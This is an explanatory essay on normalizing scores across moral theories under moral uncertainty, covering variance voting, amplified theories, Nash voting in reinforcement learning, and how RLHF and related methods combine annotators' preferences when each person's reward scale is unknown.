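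Theories that share only a unit have no common zero, so the spread of their pooled scores depends on where each theory's zero is set. Adding 100 to all of V's scores wouldn't change what V implies, but it would multiply the pool's standard deviation by about six and shrink both theories' influence accordingly. Subtracting each theory's mean before pooling avoids this.

A similar problem arises when a theory's scores depend on the facts. Suppose U and V are a single theory's scores in two possible states of the world, and its rival scores the options at 20, 10 and 0. If we average over the two states before normalizing, normalization magnifies the small gap between 8 and 12, and C wins again. Ruling out the first state then switches the choice to A, although A was best in that state on both theories. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, who credit this objection to the philosopher Christian Tarsney,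 suggest normalizing the scores of outcomes first and then averaging over theories and states together. This overrides any moral theory on which acts should not be evaluated by expected value, such as one on which a risky act is only as good as its worst possible result.

### Theories that differ only in how much is at stake

Variance voting is meant for cases where there is no fact about which theory has more at stake, and it gives strange results elsewhere. Suppose one form of utilitarianism counts only humans, and another also counts animals, each at half the value of a human. The options are an empty world, a world with 100 humans, and a world with 100 humans and 800 animals. The first theory scores them at 0, 100 and 100, and the second at 0, 100 and 500. Variance normalization would make the 100 humans count 4.6 times as much on the first theory as on the second, even though the theories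 disagree only about animals.

The strongest objection to treating normalized numbers as true comparisons involves *amplified* theories. One theory is an amplified version of another if

CW₂ = k·CW₁ + c, with k greater than 1.

The two theories rank all options and gambles in the same order, but every difference between options is k times as large on the second theory. Any normalization makes the theories identical, because s(u) is also k times as large on the second, so dividing by s(u) cancels the k.

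In one of the book's examples, Ursula thinks wrong acts are ten times as bad as wrong omissions, then comes to believe they are equally bad. She might conclude that letting someone die is as bad as she had thought killing was, or that killing is only as bad as she had thought letting someone die was. If these wrongs are all that matter on her view, the first conclusion is an amplified version of the second, with k = 10.

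The difference could affect what she should do. Suppose her old scale put the badness of letting a stranger die at 1 and of killing at 10. She has 20% credence in her new view and 80% in a theory that tells her only to keep her promises, on which breaking a promise has a badness of 1. She can save a stranger by breaking a promise. On the amplified version of her new view, saving the stranger is worth 10, so the expected benefit is 0.2 × 10 = 2, which exceeds the expected loss of 0.8 from breaking the promise. On the other version, saving the stranger is worth 1, so the expected benefit is only 0.2 and she should keep the promise. Variance normalization has to give the same answer for both versions.

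*Moral Uncertainty* argues that the two versions differ in more than their units, although a sceptic could call them the same theory. If Ursula accepts the amplified version, horror may be a fitting response to all the times she let others die, whereas if she accepts the other, it may be fitting to blame killers less. She might also find one version more plausible. Two theories with the same ranking can also give different reasons for it. For example, a utilitarian might think that killing is wrong only because it reduces well-being, or also because everyone stands in a kind of family relationship to everyone else. *Normative Uncertainty* (MacAskill 2014) had already noted that a moral theory often includes an account of the nature of value as well as an ordering.

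These differences make amplification intelligible when someone revises an earlier view, because the earlier view supplies the unit. They help less with two theories that nobody has held together. Knowing a theory's reasons isn't enough to determine how many units each reason counts for.

### Does the objection affect variance voting?

The objection applies to variance normalization as an account of how theories truly compare. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord can accept the objection and still use variance voting when no such comparison exists. If Ursula's two versions share a scale, they belong to one comparable set, and normalizing that set as a whole preserves the factor of ten.

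But accepting amplified theories could make variance voting largely unnecessary. The book suggests that "prioritarianism" may be a whole family of theories, each with the same structure and a different amplification. We could spread our credence over the family instead of saying that prioritarianism and utilitarianism can't be compared. We might give a lot of credence to versions on which an extra healthy year for a typical person in a rich country is worth about as much as on utilitarianism, and very little to a version on which it is worth a million times as much. We could then maximize expected choiceworthiness without normalizing.

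This brings back two familiar problems. First, a remote possibility can dominate the average. If the million-fold version gets a thousandth of the credence we give to prioritarianism, it alone raises prioritarianism's average scale to 1,000. The second is the two-envelopes problem, in which the average exchange rate between the two theories' units depends on which unit we hold fixed.

In their book, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord let a high-stakes theory dominate when the comparison is clear. One form of utilitarianism counts only people who already exist, and another counts everyone who will ever live. The two theories seem to agree about the value of existing people, of whom there were about 7 billion when the book appeared. The expected number of future people is at least in the tens of trillions, so the second theory would determine almost every decision that affects the long-term future,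 even at a low credence. They compare this to the physicist Edward Teller's suggestion that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Nobody would have responded by treating the end of the world as less bad to stop his hypothesis from having more influence than its rivals.

The analogy is fair for theories with a clear common unit. It also means that a theory keeps its equal say only until someone finds a convincing way to compare it with its rivals. Whether theories are comparable can therefore matter more than whether their spread is measured by variance or in some other way.

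### Comparisons that depend on the agent

*Moral Uncertainty* proposes that degrees of choiceworthiness are real properties of options, like the masses of objects. It seems possible for everything to have twice its actual mass, even though the ratios between masses would stay the same. Similarly, one theory could assign every option twice as much choiceworthiness as another theory does. This would explain what makes a comparison between theories true, but it requires abstract quantities of choiceworthiness to exist.

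In *Constructivism about Intertheoretic Comparisons*, Riedener (2019) proposes that comparisons between theories depend on the people who are uncertain about those theories. On his account, the comparisons result from ideal deliberation about what a person ought to do given their uncertainty, guided by norms for forming beliefs. One norm he discusses is conservatism, under which people should revise their existing beliefs as little as possible.

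Suppose someone has 10% credence in a theory that favours A and 90% in a theory that favours B. If ideal deliberation leads her to choose A, the gap between A and B must be at least nine times as large on the first theory. Further judgements of this kind could narrow down the ratio and so produce a scale. The account also makes sense of amplified theories, since two versions of a theory can differ in what a person ought to do when she is unsure between that theory and another.

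MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord object that an earlier view of this type, from the philosopher Jacob Ross, reverses the order of explanation. Suppose Kate has 80% credence in common-sense morality and 20% in Peter Singer's view that she must give much of her money to the poor. She may judge that she should donate, but the reason seems to be that much more is at stake if Singer is right. If so, her judgement can't also be what makes the stakes higher. Riedener's appeal to ideal deliberation offers a partial answer, because Kate's considered judgements about many cases can correct her first impression of any one. It is less clear that such judgements would lead everyone to the same scale, or that they need to.

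Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, instead compares theories by their content, including the claims that explain their scores. If two theories both value beauty, for example, we could assume that beauty matters equally on each unless we have reason to think otherwise. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord show how this can go wrong. Suppose a unit of pleasure is worth a unit of knowledge on one theory, a unit of knowledge is worth a unit of beauty on a second, and a unit of beauty is worth two units of pleasure on a third. Carrying the values across all three makes a unit of pleasure worth two units of pleasure. Tarsney replies that a person with these views needs a further belief that explains the difference. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think this assumes the comparisons that the account was supposed to justify.

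Jennifer Rose Carr tries to avoid comparing theories altogether. Her method also maximizes expected value, but it spreads a person's credence over hypotheses that aren't complete moral theories, as Aboodi (2022) explains in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*. Aboodi argues that the hard part is justifying comparisons of value, and that this problem arises even when the hypotheses aren't complete theories. For instance, someone who is unsure only whether a fish's suffering is as bad as a human's or a tenth as bad still faces the two-envelopes problem. Aboodi thinks people can put Carr's method into practice, but doesn't think it solves the problem of justification.

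### A learning agent with several moral theories

Philosophers usually apply variance voting to a single choice. An AI agent makes a series of small choices, each of which affects the choices it will face later. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) adapted variance voting to these sequential decisions, which they say had not been done before.

Their agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to high scores in the long run, and each moral theory i has its own scores. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total score that theory i can expect if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy. With k actions available and an average value of μᵢ(s), the theory's variance is

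σᵢ² = E[(1/k) Σ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s))²],

where the sum runs over the actions and E is the average over the states the agent visits. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest value of

Σ Cᵢ(Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s))/√(σᵢ² + ε),

where Cᵢ is the credence in theory i. The tiny number ε prevents division by zero for a theory that is indifferent among all actions. Since σᵢ doesn't change from one state to the next, a theory's scores can have more influence in states where it has more at stake. This resembles the broad rule that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend, which also averages the variance within each decision.

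The phrase "its usual policy" matters because the value of an action can depend on what the agent does next. In one test, the agent can stop a runaway trolley by pushing a large man onto the tracks, but first it has to lie to his guard. Lying without pushing is pointless on both theories. Q-learning, a standard method, evaluates each action as if the theory in question will also determine the next one. This gives lying a high utilitarian value, because it makes pushing possible. The agent therefore often lied but then didn't push, because the deontological objection was too strong, and this was the only result that neither theory could justify. Ecoffet and Lehman's algorithm, Variance-SARSA, uses the action the agent will actually take next, which largely eliminated the problem.

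However, the agent's policy then affects the scales that determine the policy. In an example Ecoffet and Lehman constructed, one theory favours going left by 100 points and the other favours going right by 100. After going left, the agent faces a second choice on which the theories agree, with a gap of 20 points on the theory that favours left and 4 on the other. The average variances are then 1,300 for the theory that favours left and 1,252 for the one that favours right. The smaller variance gives the second theory slightly more influence, so the agent switches to going right. But the second choice on the right has the gaps reversed, so the agent switches back, and the process never settles. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect a different algorithm could settle on going each way half the time, though they didn't test it. The problem didn't arise in their other experiments. A fixed set of weights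 for the states, such as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' fundamental prior, would stop the scales from depending on which way the agent goes.

Ecoffet and Lehman also advise merging comparable theories into one before normalizing, which is the first step of the scheme that *Moral Uncertainty* rejects. If U and V were comparable theories and the ranking-only theory had scores of 20, 10 and 0, their agent would face the updating problem described above.

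### Nash voting, stakes and compromise

For comparison, Ecoffet and Lehman also built a budget-based method called *Nash voting*. A separate learning program represents each theory, and every program starts each episode with the same budget of votes. At each step, a program can spend votes for or against any action. The agent weights each program's votes by its credence in that theory and takes the action with the highest total. The programs train in competition with each other, each learning to get the best results according to its own theory.

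The credences multiply the votes rather than the budgets, because otherwise a theory could gain votes by being split into several versions. Suppose casting n votes uses n² of a theory's budget, and credences of 40% in deontology and 60% in utilitarianism set the budgets. The theories can cast √0.4 ≈ 0.63 and √0.6 ≈ 0.77 votes, so utilitarianism wins. If someone then distinguishes two forms of deontology with a credence of 20% each, the two forms can together cast 2√0.2 ≈ 0.89 votes, and deontology wins, even though both forms recommend the same action as before.

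Under further assumptions, Nash voting turns into variance voting. Suppose votes cost their square and must be a rescaled copy of the theory's values, (Q − β)/α. Choosing β = μ minimizes the cost without affecting the result, and the smallest α that the budget allows is then the square root of the average variance. (The proof assumes that the votes don't affect which states the agent visits, which is a strong assumption for an agent that moves around.)

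Ecoffet and Lehman tested both methods on small grids. A trolley moves one square at a time towards X people, where X varies from 1 to 10. If the agent reaches a switch in time, the trolley hits one bystander instead. The utilitarian scores are −1 for switching and −X for doing nothing, and the deontological scores are −1 and 0.

When there was only one decision to make, the theory with the higher credence always won under Nash voting, whatever X was. Each program had no later decision to save votes for, so it used all its votes even when little was at stake. When an episode contained two trolley problems and the second value of X was unknown, the programs learned to save votes in low-stakes cases, and the result depended partly on X. Under variance voting, the result depended on the stakes even with a single problem.

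We can see why by simplifying the grid to one choice, with every X from 1 to 10 equally likely. The utilitarian gap, X − 1, gets substantial weight only when it is large compared with its usual size across these values of X. With equal credence in the two theories, the agent switches when X is above about 6.2. At X = 10, it switches if its credence in utilitarianism is above 37%, but at X = 2 its credence must be above 84%. Multiplying all the deontological scores by 10 doesn't change these figures. Without normalization, an agent with equal credences would switch for any X above 2 before the multiplication, but would never switch after it.

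A second test offered a compromise.

| Theory | Push the large man | Switch, hitting 2 | Do nothing, hitting X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Switching is nearly the best option on both theories when X is large. Nash voting practically never chose it, because whichever program had more weighted votes could impose its top-ranked option. Variance voting chose it whenever the credences were fairly close, and more often as X rose. In the same simplified version, variance voting switches when the credence in utilitarianism is between 40% and 80% if X is 4, and between 14% and 80% if X is 10.

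Tactical voting explains at least part of Nash voting's failure. When Ecoffet and Lehman trained the programs without giving them the identity of the opposing theory, the agent sometimes chose the compromise.

These experiments show that the algorithm can learn values accurately enough to behave as the formula predicts. They are weaker evidence about the rival method, Nash voting, because it was often unstable. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each variant only once, and when the results kept changing, they chose the plot they thought best showed the equilibrium. They also wrote the scores by hand, so the experiments don't address how to turn a real moral theory into numbers.

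### The doomsday button

Variance voting did worse when the agent also had a button that would harm a large number of people.

| Theory | Switch, hitting 1 | Do nothing, hitting X | Doomsday |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −X | −300 |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 | −10 |

Adding the doomsday button made the agent do nothing in many cases where it had previously switched, even though doomsday is the worst option on both theories and the agent never chose it. The same kind of rank reversal occurs when a city adds a car park to its list of possible parks.

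In the simplified version with one choice, the button multiplies the standard deviation of the utilitarian scores by 54 and that of the deontological scores by 9. Normalization divides by the standard deviation, so the utilitarian gap between switching and doing nothing shrinks by a factor six times as large as the deontological gap does. In voting terms, more of utilitarianism's influence goes to opposing doomsday, which leaves less for the trolley choice.

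| How often the button is present | Utilitarian standard deviation | Deontological standard deviation | Utilitarian credence needed to switch at X = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 2.6 | 0.50 | 37% |
| In one decision in 1,000 | 5.1 | 0.52 | 52% |
| Always | 140 | 4.5 | 78% |

The middle row shows that averaging over many decisions doesn't solve the problem, because squaring gives rare disasters so much weight. If we used MD instead of the standard deviation, a button that appeared in one decision in 1,000 would raise the required credence only from 33% to 34%.

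Ecoffet and Lehman point out that removing any option that is worse than another on every theory doesn't solve the problem if the agent has even a tiny credence in a theory that favours doomsday. They suggest measuring the variance only over actions the agent actually takes, but leave this for future work. Nash voting isn't affected, because the programs don't need to use votes against an action that none of them supports.

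Choosing a theory at random, with probabilities equal to the credences, would avoid the dependence on irrelevant options but create a worse danger. If a theory with 0.1% credence favours pressing a doomsday button and the agent draws a theory at every step, the agent has a 63% chance of pressing the button within 1,000 steps.

### Later work

Some later AI research also divides by standard deviation, but for other purposes. The training methods MO-GRPO and GDPO divide rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses rather than across states.

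Nick Bostrom and others have proposed another method for handling moral uncertainty, which treats theories as delegates to a parliament who reach decisions by bargaining and voting. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt examine this proposal in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2023).

Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, cite Ecoffet and Lehman but use expected choiceworthiness as their main rule. Their worked examples add the theories' scores without normalizing them. They study how circumstances should change the credences. In their example, a firefighting robot in a blockaded hospital can save either a store of insulin in the left room or an unconscious patient in the right. The robot's credence is 60% in utilitarianism and 40% in deontology. But it has little time to predict how long the blockade will last, so its utilitarian estimate for the left room is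 unreliable. One of their formulas therefore reduces the credence in utilitarianism to 20% for that room only.

The utilitarian scores are 1 for the left room and 0 for the right, and the deontological scores are 0 and 3. After the adjustment, the right room wins by 1.2 to 0.2. But it would also have won without the adjustment, by 1.2 to 0.6, because the deontological gap is three times as large as the utilitarian one. The adjustment changes the winner, from the left room to the right, only if we normalize the variances.

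The zero points also matter when each option has its own credences. Szabo and Modgil prove that this approach can choose an option that is worse than another on every theory, and they compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are combined. In their illustration, the left room scores 1 and the right room 0 on one theory, and they score 4 and 3 on the other. The right room wins by 2.61 to 2.2, because the theory with the higher scores has 87% of the credence for the right room and only 40% for the left. But if we subtract 3 from both of that theory's scores, which doesn't change its preferences, the left room wins by 1 to 0. So at least in this example, the paradox arises because the approach relies on a zero point that the theories may not have.

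Ecoffet and Lehman also suggested avoiding normalization by learning a common scale from people's judgements about what an uncertain agent should do. For example, if people think that an agent with equal credence in the two theories should switch only when X is above 4, they are treating the deontological wrong of redirecting the trolley as equal to three deaths. This is close to Riedener's view of where comparisons come from, and Ecoffet and Lehman cite his work. But researchers would have to decide whose judgements to use and what to do when they conflict.

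## Learning from many people when each person's reward scale is unknown

Ecoffet and Lehman wrote the scores for their moral theories by hand. Chatbot developers have less information, because they mostly ask people to choose between two responses. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), annotators pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict these choices by giving each response a score. Further training makes the chatbot more likely to produce high-scoring responses, while a penalty keeps it from moving too far from its original behaviour. When annotators disagree, the scores have to combine their preferences, which involves a choice of scale even if nobody makes it deliberately.

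### What a choice reveals

The usual assumption is the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which a person picks response a over response b with probability

P(a over b) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(u(a) − u(b)))).

Here u is the person's utility function, and β measures how consistently they pick the response they prefer. If β is 0, they choose at random. If β is very large, they almost always pick the response with the higher utility. Rearranging the formula gives

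ln(P(a over b)/P(b over a)) = β(u(a) − u(b)).

The left side is the *log-odds* of the choice, which we can estimate by watching someone choose many times. The right side is a product, and we can learn only its value from choices, not its separate factors. If we double someone's β and halve all their utilities, every probability stays the same. So we can't tell whether an annotator chooses consistently because their preferences are strong or because they are careful.

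We can still compare the strengths of a person's own preferences if their β stays the same. If the log-odds are 1 for choosing a over b and 2 for choosing b over c, the utility gap between b and c is twice the gap between a and b. Choices between gambles also reveal a person's utility function without fixing its unit.

Suppose Mia picks a over b 73% of the time, and Jonas picks b over a 95% of the time. Their log-odds are about 1 and 3. The table shows three explanations that fit these choices equally well.

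| Explanation | Mia's β | Mia's gap, a over b | Jonas's β | Jonas's gap, b over a | Higher total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They are equally careful | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | b |
| Jonas is three times as careful | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | Tie |
| Jonas is six times as careful | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 | a |

If we read the log-odds as strength of preference, b wins by 3 to 1. If we give Mia and Jonas equal scales, the two options tie. With only two equally weighted options, all six measures of spread give this tie.

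Reading log-odds as strength is itself a normalization, since it sets everyone's just noticeable difference equal, as Argenziano and Gilboa's rule does. With the usual 75% threshold, this difference is a log-odds of ln 3, or about 1.1. Mia's preference is then 0.9 just noticeable differences and Jonas's is 2.7. Anyone who is tired or reads carelessly loses influence under this rule.

Asking the same question twice doesn't help show which explanation is true, because under either one Mia repeats her answer about 61% of the time and Jonas about 90%.

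An inconsistent annotator may also have no real preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators from existing feedback data, the majority judgment of whether a prompt was harmful changed in 18.6% of cases, and average ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. But they accept that someone who picks one response 75% of the time may have a weak, genuine preference. Equal scaling would magnify the inferred preferences of both kinds of annotator, while treating log-odds as preference strength would give both little weight.

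### What a pooled model does

Most systems ignore who made each choice and fit one reward function to all the data. If Mia and Jonas answer equally often, a wins 39% of the comparisons, the average of Mia's 73% and Jonas's 5%. The fitted function therefore ranks b above a, with log-odds of 0.45. If a second person with Mia's preferences joins, a wins 50.3% and the function ranks a above b. Equal scaling also puts a ahead, by 2 to 1, but adding up the log-odds still puts b ahead, by about 3 to 2.

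With more than two responses, the pooled model ranks them by their *Borda scores*, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain. A response's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. At the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate must equal its actual one, since otherwise a small change in its reward would improve the fit. The predicted win rate rises with the reward, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. (The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can give each response any reward.)

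Borda scores depend on which alternatives people see, so the pooled model has a reference distribution too. Suppose three people in five prefer a to b, and everyone always picks the response they prefer. With only these two responses, a wins. If we add c, a slightly worse paraphrase of b, then a beats each of the others 60% of the time. But b beats a 40% of the time and c every time, for an average of 70%, so b wins. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular risk for language models, which can produce many versions of the same answer.

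Some developers replace the annotators' answers to each question with the majority's choice before fitting the model. This makes the ranking depend on how many comparisons each response wins by majority, and it discards all information about consistency.

Even without this step, a pooled model limits how much a strong preference can count. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which 70% of people have Mia's mild preference for one option and 30% strongly prefer the other. The first option wins at least 0.7 × 73% = 51% of comparisons, so the pooled model ranks it higher however strong the minority's preference is.

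They also derive a formula for how much each person counts, assuming that utilities are weighted sums of a response's features and that the differences between responses are normally distributed. Under these assumptions, the pooled model adds up people's utilities, measured in log-odds, after multiplying each person's by the average of p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the person picks the first response in a pair. This average is 0.25 for someone who chooses at random and close to zero for someone who is nearly certain of every choice.

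In Aouad and colleagues' formula, the multiplier shrinks no faster than the utilities grow, so people who care more still contribute at least as much to the pooled model. This is milder than their conclusion that the model ignores the people who care most. If the gaps in someone's log-odds have a standard deviation of 1, the person contributes 0.21. The contribution rises to 0.30 for a standard deviation of 2 and 0.39 for 10, but never exceeds 0.40. In the limit of large standard deviations, the pooled model divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, which is variance normalization. For people whose choices are close to random, it adds up the log-odds. Under these assumptions, standard RLHF therefore already falls between the two rules, although nobody designed it to.

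### The Sign Estimator

Aouad and colleagues want to recover the population's average utility. Their model assumes that everyone's choices are equally random, so the average utility is an average of log-odds, as in the first row of Mia and Jonas's table.

Their method looks for the reward function that correctly predicts the most choices, ignoring how large the predicted gaps are. This works if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, so that each person's deviation is matched by another person's equal and opposite deviation. More than half of all choices then go to the response with the higher average utility. The method recovers the relative importance of each feature but not the overall size of the average, so they scale the resulting list of weights to length 1, rather than scaling each person's weights.

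In an example from the paper's appendix, half the users give two features the weights (2, −1) and the other half (0, 1). The average is (1, 0), so the second feature shouldn't matter. The pooled model discounts the first group more because its members choose more consistently. It therefore gives the second feature about 0.23 times the weight of the first. The Sign Estimator recovers the correct average.

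To test the method on realistic preferences, Aouad and colleagues simulated 200 people by giving their survey answers to a language model, GPT-4o-mini. The model estimated how likely each simulated person was to choose one chatbot response over another, using 43,834 pairs of responses. The researchers fitted a utility function to each person's probabilities and treated the average of these functions as the truth. The angle between the estimated and true weights was 63° with the pooled model and 41° with the Sign Estimator. The pooled model ranked 12% of pairs incorrectly, compared with 8% for the Sign Estimator. When the researchers magnified the differences between people twelvefold, these shares rose to 18% and 11%.

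These are substantial improvements, especially as the simulated people didn't meet the symmetry assumption exactly. But the estimates are getting closer to an average that gives more weight to people about whom GPT-4o-mini made more confident predictions. The method also can't fix the example with the 70% majority, where the symmetry assumption fails badly. The first option still wins 51% of comparisons there, so the Sign Estimator chooses it too.

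### Scaling each user separately

If a system records who made each choice, it can learn a separate reward function for each user and rescale it. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) does this by summarizing a few of a user's comparisons as a short list of numbers, which the reward model takes as an extra input. On a test with two types of user, one preferring helpful responses and the other honest ones, the paper's GPT-2 model predicted 75% of choices correctly, compared with 50% for a pooled model.

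They found that the learned rewards had vastly different scales for different users, which made it hard to train one system to serve them all. The Bradley–Terry model makes this likely when a user's choices never vary, because a larger reward gap always fits such choices better. The size of the learned gap then depends on details such as when training stops.

Poddar and colleagues compared four ways of handling this in a simulated maze, where different users wanted a robot to go to different places:

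- leaving the rewards unscaled
- dividing each user's rewards by that user's average reward
- dividing all rewards by the highest reward for any user
- replacing each reward with the average probability that the user would prefer that state to another one

The last method had the highest success rate, and dividing by the average did extremely badly. In a second task, where a robot arm moved a box, dividing by the highest reward did about as well as using probabilities.

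It's unsurprising that dividing by the average fails, because comparisons don't determine a zero point. We can add any constant to a user's rewards and still fit the same comparisons. Dividing by the average makes the rewards enormous if it happens to be close to zero, and reverses their order if it's negative. A standard deviation doesn't have this problem, but the paper didn't test one.

The winning method puts everyone's rewards between 0 and 1, but it doesn't equalize their spread. Mia's gap between a and b becomes 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46, and Jonas's becomes 0.90. Adding up these rewards across users who saw the same alternatives would rank the responses the same way as the pooled model, because each response's total would be proportional to its Borda score. Poddar and colleagues don't add them up, because they want to give each user a system that follows that user's own preferences.

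Scaling each user also takes a lot of data. In Aouad and colleagues' simulations, each sampled user answered five questions. If Mia compared a and b five times, there would be a 21% chance that she picked a every time, which would make her estimated log-odds infinite.

### Anchors with a fixed meaning

Another approach is to ask people how responses compare with fixed standards, such as "good enough to use" and "as good as an expert's answer". *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that two such standards are enough to fix the scale in a related model. In that model, each response has an average utility r, and its utility varies around r with standard deviation s. Multiplying every r and s by the same positive number leaves all choice probabilities unchanged, so comparing responses only with each other can't determine the scale.

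Now suppose we also know how often a response's utility exceeds two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. Let z₁ and z₂ be the numbers of standard deviations by which r lies above each threshold. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

For example, we can set the thresholds at 0 and 1. If 84% of judgements put a response above the lower threshold and 50% put it above the upper one, then z₁ is about 1 and z₂ is 0. So s and r are both about 1.

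Fang and colleagues trained reward models on four datasets in which annotators often disagreed. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with anchors on one of these datasets, MultiPref, scored 80.4% on RewardBench, a test of reward models. A plain Bradley–Terry model scored 71.7%, and a model with a variable s but no anchors scored 73.2%. On a second test, PPE-P, the anchored model did slightly worse than the plain one (58.2% against 59.3%). A smaller model kept most of the improvement on RewardBench with half the anchor labels.

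However, the labels for the anchors came from other AI models rather than the annotators. Fang and colleagues also pooled the annotators, so s measures how much opinions about a response vary, not how strongly any one person feels.

To compare Mia and Jonas, we would have to ask each of them to compare responses with the anchors. Suppose Mia prefers a response at the upper anchor to one at the lower anchor with log-odds of 2, and Jonas does so with log-odds of 6. Their log-odds between a and b are 1 and 3, so each person's gap is half the distance between the anchors, and a and b tie. If both had log-odds of 2 for the anchors, Jonas's gap would be three times Mia's and b would win.

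This assumes that moving from one anchor to the other is worth the same to everyone, so it is a form of range normalization whose endpoints are set by a description. The description must also mean the same thing to everyone, but Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. Consistency tests won't detect this difference, because each annotator can apply their own meaning consistently.

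Payments are a more direct measure of how much people care. If Mia would pay $2 to get option a and Jonas would pay $1 to get option b, option a wins even though Jonas chooses more consistently. But this measure favours the rich. Giving everyone an equal budget of points instead is itself a normalization.

### Matching people through shared items

On many platforms, each person rates only a tiny fraction of the items. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) shows that scaling each person's ratings separately then fails even when everyone agrees. Suppose two users have the same opinions about videos, but the first has seen videos worth 7, 8 and 9, and the second has seen videos worth 1, 7 and 9. Range normalization gives the first user scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the second 0, 0.75 and 1. The gap between the videos worth 7 and 9, which both have seen, is 1 for the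 first user and 0.25 for the second. Allouah and colleagues prove that every reasonable method that normalizes each person's scores without using anyone else's has this kind of problem.

Their method, Mehestan, starts with range normalization and then corrects it using shared items. For each pair of users, it calculates the ratio of one user's score gaps to the other's on the items both have scored. It averages these ratios over the other users to get each person's scaling factor. In the example, it would make the two users' gaps between the shared videos equal. A similar step lines up the zero points. The method then takes something close to the median of the rescaled scores for each item. Every step limits the effect of any single user, because otherwise fake accounts could distort other people's scales as well as the final scores.

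To test Mehestan, Allouah and colleagues simulated 150 voters and 300 items. All honest voters had the same true preferences but expressed them on different scales. Half of them never scored the best fifth of the items, and the other half never scored the worst fifth. Mehestan recovered the true scores well once voters had rated enough items, while range normalization followed by a median did not. When voters rated very few items, range normalization did better, probably because too few voters had rated the same items.

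The guarantee and the simulation both concern honest voters who agree, so they show that Mehestan can remove differences in how people use a scale. When people disagree, the method has to assume that the gaps between shared items matter equally to everyone on average. Mia and Jonas share only a and b, so Mehestan would give them equal scales and produce a tie. A user who cares unusually strongly about the most popular videos would lose influence over all other videos.

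Tournesol, a platform on which volunteers compare online videos, uses an adapted version of Mehestan, described in *Solidago* (2022). The original method was too slow for Tournesol's server, and most users aren't active enough for it. In the adapted version, the platform first picks as calibration users those who have compared the most videos, among users with a high enough trust score. It then matches everyone else's scale to theirs. The method now assumes that the most active users' gaps are a suitable standard for everyone.

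### How much average utility can training lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how far training on comparisons can fall short of the highest possible average utility. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means the method can lose half of the highest possible average utility.

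They prove that if each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

even with unlimited users. This is about 1.7 when β is 3 and 5 when β is 10.

The proof uses a minority with a strong preference that comparisons can't reveal. Suppose β is 10, and 4.8% of users get a utility of 1 from option a and 0 from every other option. Everyone else gets 0 from a and 0.01 from each of the others. The minority picks a almost every time, and the majority picks it 47.5% of the time, so a wins half its comparisons. The other options also tie with one another, so nothing in the data distinguishes a from the rest, although its average utility is 0.048 and theirs is about 0.0095.

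One method, *Nash learning from human feedback*, achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a policy that people prefer at least half the time to any other policy the developers allow, rather than giving responses individual scores. Standard RLHF does worse. Without a penalty for moving away from the original chatbot, its distortion can be roughly β or more for large β, though never more than the square of the formula above. With the penalty, the distortion can grow exponentially with β.

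The exponential result comes from comparisons with a response that the chatbot can't use. Suppose again that β is 10. One user in 5,000 gets a utility of 1 from b and 0 from a and c, while everyone else gets 1 from c, 0.1 from a and 0 from b. Both a and b nearly always lose to c, but b wins slightly more often (0.0245% against 0.0223%). If nearly all comparisons involve c, the pooled model gives b a higher reward than a. If the original chatbot practically never produces c and the penalty keeps it that way, training moves the chatbot towards b, although a's average utility is 500 times b's.

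This case is very contrived, because people would have to see c more than 20,000 times as often as a or b. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether the distortion can be this large when the comparisons come from the chatbot's own distribution of responses. They also apply their results to Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks AI models by fitting a pooled Bradley–Terry model to users' votes. It shows new and highly ranked models more often, which concerns them because some uneven ways of choosing pairs allow unlimited distortion.

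All these results assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same β. As Gölz and colleagues note, the first assumption is weaker than range normalization or unit-sum, since people with mild preferences needn't use the whole range. But the shared β already makes strength of preference comparable between people, because it lets log-odds measure it on the same scale for everyone. If β could differ, someone who picks an option 95% of the time might gain 1 from it or only 0.001. In an evenly split population, a method that picks one option could then get a thousandth of the possible average utility.

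Distortion is a ratio, so it also depends on the zero point. If we added 1 to everyone's utilities in the example with the 4.8% minority, the averages would be 1.048 and 1.0095, and the loss would look negligible.

### Which scale do proposals for multi-user AI use?

Halpern and colleagues' survey covers many methods for combining people's feedback, most of which use only the share of people who prefer one response to the other in each pair. These methods can't give anyone an individual scale, because they don't record who made which choice.

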